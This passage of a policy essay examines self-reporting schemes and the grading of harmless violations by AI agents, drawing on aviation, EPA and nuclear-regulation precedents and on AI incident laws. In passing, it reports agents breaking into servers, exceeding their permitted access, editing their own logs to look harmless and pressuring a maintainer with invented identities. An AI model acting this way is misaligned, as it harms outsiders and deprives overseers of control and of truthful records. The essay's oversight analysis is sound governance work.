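The authority also saves money, because it does not have to inspect companies that have already reported. Suppose it oversees 1,000 companies, and 400 of them have committed a violation. Inspecting a quarter of all 1,000 at $5,000 each costs $1.25 million. If the 400 report themselves, the authority can inspect a quarter of the other 600 for $750,000, and any company that stays silent still faces the same chance of inspection. Companies that dislike risk also benefit from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain payment. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, as when a company discloses a toxic spill in time to contain it.

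If companies that report pay nothing, the threat of a fine no longer gives them a reason to prevent violations. The table shows what the storage company would do at different charges if it could buy a lock for $50,000 a year and did not have to pay damages.

| Charge per reported skip | Cost of reporting 100 skips | Would it report a skip? | Would it buy the lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Yes | No |
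| $400 | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| $1,900 | $190,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $3,000 | $300,000 | No, since silence costs $200,000 | Yes |

Immunity from fines does less harm if the company can and will pay for every loss, because the threat of damages is then enough to make it buy the lock.

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that people know what they have done, but a deployer may have to pay for monitoring to find out. If the storage company bought the $40,000 system, cut its skips to 50 and reported all of them at $1,900 each, it would spend $135,000 a year. That is less than the $200,000 it pays without monitoring, so the charge for self-reports would solve Arlen's problem here. But if monitoring revealed all 100 skips without reducing them, the company would spend $230,000 and would save money by not monitoring. Monitoring would then be worth buying only if the charge were below $1,600 per skip.

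The charge should also rise as the authority gathers evidence. A company that reports before anyone suspects it should pay about $2,000 per skip. Once the authority has demanded the logs and has a 90% chance of finding each skip, the charge should be close to $7,200.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that penalty reductions for self-reporting were often too small in practice. Some companies also know that they are unlikely to be caught. If a company's real chance of detection were 5%, staying silent would cost it only $400 per skip on average, so it would not pay $1,900 to report one.

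### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

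The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

- Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons.
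- The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who made it. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.
- If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it generally waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not show a lack of competence, and the person must have had no violation in the previous five years.

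The FAA's scheme waives the penalty for an honest first mistake but not for deliberate or repeated ones. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record. A storage company that had seen 100 skipped checks in last year's log would not qualify under similar rules.

Granting immunity to pilots is also safer than granting it to deployers would be. A pilot who reports every mistake still has a strong reason to avoid making more, because the pilot is on the plane. The manager of a storage company does not share its customers' risk.

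The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. That gives investigators plenty of examples, but NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more people have decided to report.

The FAA has a separate disclosure programme for airlines, and one case shows how it can fail. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An airline had to stop a violation to qualify for leniency, but an FAA supervisor allowed Southwest to keep flying the planes for several days. Inspections found cracks in six of them, but nobody was hurt. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A company should not be allowed to continue a violation because it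 has reported it.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers leniency to companies, so its policy is a closer model for deployers. It introduced the policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. There are nine conditions:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance.
- It was not already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation.
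- It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
- It did so before the government or someone else would probably have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent another one.
- It had no similar violation at the same site in the past three years, and no wider pattern of violations.
- The violation caused no serious harm and created no imminent and substantial danger.
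- The company cooperated with the EPA.

An EPA penalty combines a charge for the seriousness of the violation with a charge for the money the company saved by it. A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the charge for seriousness, and one that meets all but the first condition has that charge cut by 75%. The EPA can still collect what the company saved.

Collecting those savings avoids much of the trouble with full immunity. If the storage company saved $50,000 by going without a lock, it would have to pay $50,000 when it reported its skipped checks, so it would gain nothing from this, although it would not lose much either.

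The policy is designed mainly for harmless violations, but it excludes the most dangerous near misses. There is a good reason for this, since a company should not escape a penalty just because luck prevented a disaster. But other companies could learn the most from near misses. An authority could solve this by giving companies that report them a smaller penalty reduction instead of none.

The second condition conflicts with a duty to monitor. If the law required the storage company to monitor its agent, the company would get no credit for reporting what it found. A legislature that adopted both the duty and the credit would have to drop this condition.

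Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that sites were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a company reports only because it fears being caught. Short and Toffel's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that sites that disclosed went on to improve their compliance, and that regulators inspected them less. But companies chose whether to disclose, so some of those that did may have been improving anyway.

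### Reports of trivial violations

Companies may also report trivial violations and keep quiet about serious ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found some support for this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). Violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor, and many concerned reporting or record-keeping, while the EPA's own inspections found more serious violations.

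Companies may have hidden the serious violations, or corrected them without telling anyone. They may also have had more minor violations to report. Either way, an authority that judged a company's safety by its self-reports would overestimate it.

Reports of trivial violations also cost money to process. If 10,000 deployers each reported 100 skipped checks a year and each report cost $20 to process, the authority would spend $20 million a year. Kaplow and Shavell accept that for minor acts it may be better not to ask for reports, and to penalise only the violations that inspectors find.

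They also show that self-reporting saves money only if qc is greater than (1 − q)d, where q is the chance of detection, c is the cost of examining someone and d is the cost of processing a payment. With a 25% chance of detection, d must be less than a third of c. For a $5,000 inspection, that limit is about $1,667, well above the likely cost of processing a payment. If software can examine a deletion job for $3, the limit is $1. Self-reports are therefore most useful when an authority cannot get the logs or cannot understand them without the company's help.

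The reply to the objection is that minor violations can reveal a pattern and companies can report them in bulk. The same 10,000 deployers could each send quarterly summaries, which would cut the cost to $800,000. They would report each near miss separately and immediately. A missing record may also matter more than it seems if it would have revealed other violations.

### Which AI laws reach harmless events

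The main AI reporting laws mostly require developers to report harm. The table compares them with the OECD's definitions, which have influenced legislation but are not binding.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Does it reach harmless events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by member states, or €15 million or 3% of turnover if the AI Office is in charge | Rarely |
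| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, for large developers | Only some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much as in California |
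| OECD definitions | Nobody | None | None | Yes, as "hazards" |

Both EU duties depend on the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
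- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the breach of fundamental rights law can happen without injury or damage. An agent that read people's medical files without permission might commit such a breach even if nobody suffered as a result, but one that skipped a backup check or an allergy check would not. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to follow the OECD's approach wherever possible, but the Act does not require reports of what the OECD calls hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

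The EU's medical device regulation has a wider reporting rule, under which a manufacturer must report an incident that "might have led" to a patient's death or serious harm. If the hospital's agent counted as a medical device, its manufacturer might have to report an allergic patient's narrow escape. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 73, which requires an additional report for AI medical devices only when fundamental rights are breached.

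Article 73 places the main reporting duty on the provider, but the 15-day deadline can run from when a deployer learns of a serious incident. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. These duties have little effect yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The storage company's agent will probably fall outside those rules anyway.

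Under EU data protection law, ordinary deployers must already report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Unauthorised access can count as a breach even if nobody misuses the data, but a skipped backup check does not count if the files survive.

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

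OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, shows how narrow the reporting requirement is. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that California officials placed the break-in below the state's threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no escape so far has clearly met that threshold, and that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois use essentially the same definition.

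The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered incidents that clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a serious failure of controls. Later amendments replaced that definition with one close to California's. The earlier version could have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and possibly AISI's incident if the deployer had been a large developer.

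Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules covered the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack met the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has advised that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its advice is not binding.

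OpenAI reported the attack, and also a case that was even less likely to qualify. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. No published account showed the kind of harm that makes a report mandatory under the Act. Companies therefore sometimes report more than they must, at least when the event is already likely to become public.

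Companies report incidents less promptly when they can choose the time. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

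American federal agencies have published a broader definition, but it is voluntary. As Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

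In one example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, so the model used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this harmless violation to the government, and it looks much like a control incident under the federal definition.

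Most of these deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, which raises Arlen's problem again. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that started on detection would not have shortened the first two months of that delay. A company that did not monitor its agents might never have to report, so a reporting duty needs a duty to monitor as well.

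### Whether a report can be used against the company

An honest report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a claimant, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. An honest report from the hospital whose manager ignored three alerts could give a prosecutor the proof of recklessness they needed.

The AI Act gives little protection to companies that report. Under Article 73, an authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days, and the article does not grant immunity. The AI Office may use information it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the Act, but those purposes include fines. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported its own violation, but the Act does not fix a reduction. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that the Act should fix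 one, because a company can't compare the cost of reporting with the cost of silence without knowing them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may make it easier for a company to report a doubtful case, as Hennis thinks, but it does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. In requests for information, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they have changed, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

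California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from competitors and journalists, but SB 53 has no general rule against the attorney general using a report in a lawsuit.

German data protection law gives companies that report their own data breaches stronger protection. In proceedings to fine a company, an authority may use the company's breach notification only if the company agrees. The authority can still investigate and rely on evidence from other sources. This is similar to the FAA's rule for pilots, and it would suit harmless violations by AI agents because a company could report honestly without its report being used to fine it. The company could not, however, keep the agent's log out of the proceedings by attaching it to the report.

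GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses a broader exchange in which companies would gain immunity from liability if they accepted outside audits and disclosed their practices.

Immunity from damages for companies that report their own violations is unfair to people who have already lost something. If a violation was harmless, the immunity deprives nobody of compensation at first. But if a customer discovers three years later that an archive is missing, the immunity should not apply. Otherwise a company could gain immunity by reporting a deletion as harmless before anyone had looked for the damage.

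## How an audit should grade violations that did no harm

After a deployer reports a harmless violation, or an authority finds one in a log, an auditor has to decide how serious it was. Just counting violations would give a skipped check on a temporary file the same weight as a skipped check on a customer's only archive. The auditor has to work out what the agent did, which rule it broke, how dangerous that was, what prevented the harm and whether the violation is likely to happen again.

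### What the log has to contain

An ordinary agent log lists the tools the agent used and the settings it gave them. This shows that the storage company's agent deleted a file, but it may not show whether the agent broke a rule. Cao and colleagues, who found that successful tasks can hide violations, describe a fuller record that separates what the agent read, changed and told people, and includes the policy in force and the replies from other systems. With this record, if the agent told a customer that a backup existed, an auditor can check whether it had looked for one.

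For each deletion, the storage company should record:

- the version of the model and the instructions it was following
- whether the agent looked for a backup, and what the search returned
- whether a backup existed at that moment, according to the backup system and not the agent
- any approval, delay or block that applied, and who intervened
- what the company later did to look for damage

The third item is easy to lose because backups expire. An auditor in September may be unable to find out whether a file deleted in March had a copy. The company should also keep the log where the agent cannot change it, since an agent in AISI's incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

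An agent's log does not show what the staff knew, so the auditor also needs alerts, emails and meeting minutes. For example, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack.

### Which rule the agent broke

The auditor next has to find the exact rule and its source, which might be a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the deployer's own policy. Sometimes the rule does not apply. If the storage company's policy exempts temporary files, for example, deleting one without a check is not a violation. If the instructions were contradictory, as some of AISI's were, the auditor should record a fault in the instructions as well as in what the agent did.

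Software can test some rules exactly. For example, if an agent must search for a backup before deleting a file, a simple program can find every violation in a complete log. For a rule such as "describe the refund policy accurately", a person or another AI model has to judge each conversation, and those judgments will sometimes be wrong.

### How American regulators grade failures at nuclear plants

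The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded safety failures by colour since 2000, including failures that hurt nobody. Its inspectors first ask whether the operator failed to meet a standard it could reasonably have met. For most equipment failures, they then estimate how much the failure raised the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to break down.

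| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator corrects the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most intensive inspection, and possibly an order to shut down |

Suppose a plant has a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year when everything works, and a 7 in 100,000 chance when one emergency pump is broken. If the pump was broken for a tenth of a year, the failure added 0.1 × 5 in 100,000, or 5 in 1,000,000. That is a white finding, even if nobody needed the pump during that time. (These figures are invented.)

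In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama found that a valve in an emergency cooling system would not open. It had probably been stuck for more than a year. No accident had required the valve, but the NRC graded the failure red in May 2011 because the plant might have depended on it in a serious fire. The main consequence was a long programme of extra inspections.

Most findings are green. If a green finding involves a breach of a legal requirement, the NRC normally records a "non-cited violation", without a formal citation or a fine. In return, the operator must comply again within a reasonable time and enter the problem in its corrective action programme, a system for tracking and fixing faults. Wilful violations do not normally qualify. The NRC leaves even less serious violations, which it calls minor, out of most inspection reports, but the operator still has to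 correct them.

The NRC seldom fines operators for a coloured finding alone. It mostly reserves fines for wilful violations, actual harm and conduct that obstructs its work, such as giving it false information. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC graded the failure red and in 2005 proposed a fine of $5.45 million, partly because the operator had given it inaccurate information.

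### Plant risk models and what is missing for agents

The NRC can do this because every plant has a risk model. The model starts with events such as a loss of outside power and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators break. To grade a failure, an analyst marks the broken part as unavailable and runs the model again.

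Nobody has an equivalent of the nuclear risk models for most AI agents. Those models measure one bad outcome, core damage, while an agent might delete an archive, release the wrong medicine or break into a stranger's server. Failure rates for agents also go out of date quickly. A pump behaves much as it did last year, but an update or a new prompt can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. Opus 5's results also differed by a factor of about 30 between AISI's simulations and Anthropic's.

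Agents can also work against the safeguards. A plant risk model multiplies the chances that separate safeguards will fail, after allowing for common causes such as a flood. But a broken pump does not try to disable the backup pump, whereas an agent in AISI's incident invented identities to pressure the maintainer who was blocking it. An auditor who treated the safeguards against such an agent as independent could greatly underestimate the risk.

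The NRC also stations its own inspectors at the plants. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that existing supervision of AI agents is too intermittent for regulators to oversee them effectively or intervene when necessary.

Where the NRC has no probabilities, as in emergency planning and security, it uses decision charts based on questions such as whether an essential function failed completely or only worked less well than it should. A regulator for AI agents could begin with similar charts and use probabilities where a deployer has good records.

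### Grading the storage company

The storage company has such records. Suppose an authority grades each fault by the expected loss it adds each year, with green below $10,000, white up to $100,000, yellow up to $1 million and red above that. These limits are invented, but like the NRC's they rise by a factor of ten. If the loss estimate is off by a factor of two, the colour will often still be right, but a fine equal to the expected loss would be off by the same factor.

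A single skipped check adds $2,000 in expected loss, so it would be graded green on its own. But all 100 skips last year had the same cause, the missing lock, so the auditor should grade them together, at $200,000, which is yellow. The NRC similarly counts how long a pump was broken.

The estimate should use only what the company could have known at the time. Suppose the backup software had a hidden defect that made each skip ten times as dangerous. If nobody could have known about it, the finding stays yellow. If the supplier sent a warning halfway through the year and the company ignored it, the 50 later skips count at $20,000 each, which raises the total to $1.1 million and makes the finding red.

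The auditor must then decide **whether a safeguard or chance** prevented the harm. If the company holds every deletion for 24 hours, and tests show that its engineers catch 90% of the bad ones, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the grade to white. The tests matter because even a hold that catches only one bad deletion in ten will look effective on the day it works. If the data survived only because a customer happened to keep a copy, the company gets no reduction. The 0.2% chance of loss already reflects how often a skip does no damage, so counting that luck again would understate the danger.

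The last step is **recurrence**. If the company installs a lock and the skips stop, it has one yellow finding. If it claims to have fixed the agent and there are 100 more skips next year, the correction failed, and the authority should respond more severely even though the risk is the same. The auditor can test the fix sooner by having the company rerun old jobs on a copy of its system. If the agent still skipped 1% of checks, 300 reruns would contain no skips only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). But 20 reruns would contain none about 82% of the time, so 20 clean reruns would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

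### Why most flags can be wrong

All this assumes the auditor has found real violations. Suppose the rule needs interpretation, so an AI judge reads 10,000 runs, 100 of which contain a violation. The judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
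| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The judge is fairly accurate on each run, but there are 99 times as many clean runs as runs with a violation, so its rare mistakes on clean runs outnumber the violations it catches.

If the authority automatically fined the deployer $2,000 per flag, the deployer would owe $1.17 million, including $990,000 for runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A deployer whose agent never broke the rule would still owe $1 million. Most deployers facing such fines would give up the agent or lobby for a more lenient judge, and either might be cheaper than preventing the 100 violations.

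A flag should therefore start a review, not trigger a fine. If each review costs $30, the 585 reviews cost $17,550. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the real violations and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false alarms. They would confirm about 86 real violations and 10 false alarms, so about 90% of the confirmed cases would be right. The deployer should still be able to contest a confirmed case. To reach 90% without reviewers, the judge would have to mistakenly flag only about 0.1% of clean runs.

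A judge's record in a study can mislead a deployer. Cao and colleagues confirmed about 95% of the flags they read. The judge in the table would do equally well if half of all runs contained a violation, with 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones. Violations were common in that study, and the researchers gave their judge information about the correct solution to each task. A deployer will often have neither frequent violations nor that information.

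An authority can estimate the total number of violations without knowing which flags are right. If all 10,000 runs were clean, the judge would be expected to flag 5% of them, or 500. The authority subtracts those 500 from the 585 actual flags and divides the remaining 85 by 0.85, the difference between the judge's flagging rates for violations and for clean runs. This gives 100, the correct number. But if the authority wrongly believed that the judge flagged 5.5% of clean runs, it would get about 41. The method is useful for deciding which deployers to inspect, but it is too sensitive to small errors to be used for setting fines.

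An auditor would have to read about 940 unflagged runs, on average, to find one of the ten missed violations. It takes less work to insert runs with known violations and count how many the judge catches.

The storage company's backup checks avoid much of this trouble because a simple program can compare deletions with searches. Regulators and deployers have good reason to write rules that software can check exactly, as long as the rules still address the real danger.

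### Rules that the deployer wrote for itself

The storage company's policy requires a backup check before every deletion. Suppose a rival has no such policy, and its agent deletes 10,000 files a year without checking for backups. If each unchecked deletion carries the same risk, the rival's expected loss is $20 million a year, 100 times the storage company's, but its agent has broken no company rule. An authority that charged $2,000 for each breach of a deployer's own policy would charge the storage company $200,000 and the rival nothing. The storage company could avoid the charge next year by dropping the backup requirement from its policy.

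Penalties should depend on a minimum standard that applies to both companies. An auditor would ask whether a reasonable deployer would have checked for backups, and would give the rival a red finding. If the storage company also required a second approval for large deletions, and its agent skipped that approval 40 times but always found a backup first, the company should record and correct the lapses but face no penalty for them.

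Similarly, NRC inspectors can record a finding when an operator fails to meet its own standard. They grade the danger in the usual way, but issue a citation only if the operator also broke a legal requirement. In negligence cases, many American courts let a jury consider a company's safety rules as evidence of what care was reasonable, without treating those rules as the legal standard.

A company could exploit this leniency by writing strict rules for show and ignoring them. If it advertised the rules, an authority may be able to sue for deception. If it did not, repeated breaches are still a sign that its managers do not control the agent, and a good reason to inspect the company more closely. The written rule may also show that the company understood the danger, which would matter if the agent fell below the minimum standard.

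### Keeping the result from the grader

Outcome bias is a reason to hide the result from whoever grades the violation. The grader can be told that the company had a 24-hour hold and how well the hold performed in tests, but not whether it worked in this case.

The grader should receive harmless violations mixed with some that caused losses, with the results removed from all of them. If the set included only harmless cases, the grader would know that every case had ended well. After grading, the auditor can reveal the results and change a grade, but only with a written reason, such as a loss that suggests the risk was higher than anyone thought.

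Hiding the outcome from graders will not work for famous incidents. Everyone who might grade the attack on Hugging Face, for example, already knows what happened. In such cases, two graders could work separately and then explain any difference between their estimates.

### From correction to suspension

The response should rise with the grade, and again if the fault returns after the deployer says it has fixed it.

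| Grade | First finding | If the fault returns |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Correct it and keep a record, without a citation | Formal notice |
| White | Formal notice with a deadline, then a follow-up check | Penalty |
| Yellow | Penalty and an outside review of the cause | Suspension of the agent's power to do the risky task |
| Red | Suspension until tests show that the correction works, with a penalty if the deployer was at fault | Longer suspension and a higher penalty |

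Hiding a violation should move the deployer up a step, and reporting it early should reduce any penalty. This scheme relies on penalties more than the NRC does because an authority that visits a deployer once a year has fewer other ways to influence it. The NRC has inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down, which costs the operator a great deal in lost electricity sales.

Because its finding was yellow, **the storage company** would pay a penalty for the missing lock that exceeds the $50,000 a year it saved by not having one. It would also have to install a lock and pass the 300 reruns. If the agent started skipping checks again, the authority would suspend its power to delete files but let it continue with other work. Before doing so, the authority should check how carefully employees would do the deletions, because customers would be less safe if employees skipped more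 checks than the agent.

AISI's incident is a near miss that suits a decision chart better than an estimated loss, since nobody can say with much confidence what the malicious code would have cost. A red grade seems right because a stranger, rather than AISI's own safeguards, stopped the code, and because agents acted against outsiders in ten runs, not just one. That grade would mean suspending similar tests until AISI had better controls, which is roughly what AISI did. AISI also published an account promptly, which is a reason not to add a fine.

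AISI's other case would get a lower grade. An agent tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems, but they were secure enough to withstand the attempt. If tests confirmed that the systems would usually withstand such attempts, a white finding would be enough.

An authority should be able to stop a dangerous task at once, before it grades the violation and settles the penalty. The NRC took more than six months to make its final decision on the Browns Ferry valve, and a deployer may replace its agent's model in that much time.

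### What AI companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have under the accord: internal controls over their most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

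The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

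None of these commitments mentions harmless violations or how to grade them, but some could cover such violations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model can gain such access without damaging anything. The companies also agreed to correct the problems that their teams and auditors identify, a commitment that does not depend on harm either. The accord covers only companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it would not apply to the storage company's skipped checks, but an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would clearly be relevant.

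The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Stan points out that the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them, while another could pay for a thorough review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open. The audit's scope matters especially for harmless violations, because an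 auditor who sees only the incidents a company has chosen to disclose cannot tell how many others there were.

The government's AI task force has already responded to one harmless violation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that visa applications from Anthropic's test model prompted the task force to tell companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Without a grading system, its staff will have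 to decide case by case whether 20 incomplete visa forms deserve the same attention as an attack on another company's servers.

Ordinary deployers can already buy audits that look for failures before anyone is hurt. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests a company's controls over areas such as security. If the storage company had listed the backup check as one of its controls, an accountant who found sampled deletions made without it would normally report an exception, even if no files were lost. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines this examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The service includes technical tests every quarter, which is clearly better than testing annually when software changes so often.

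Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, grade failures as major or minor, depending mainly on whether they cast doubt on the management system as a whole. That test is sensible for awarding a certificate, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a failure was. An isolated skipped allergy check could count as minor although it might have killed a patient. A company that had never carried out the required internal audits would probably have a major failure even if its agent was safe.
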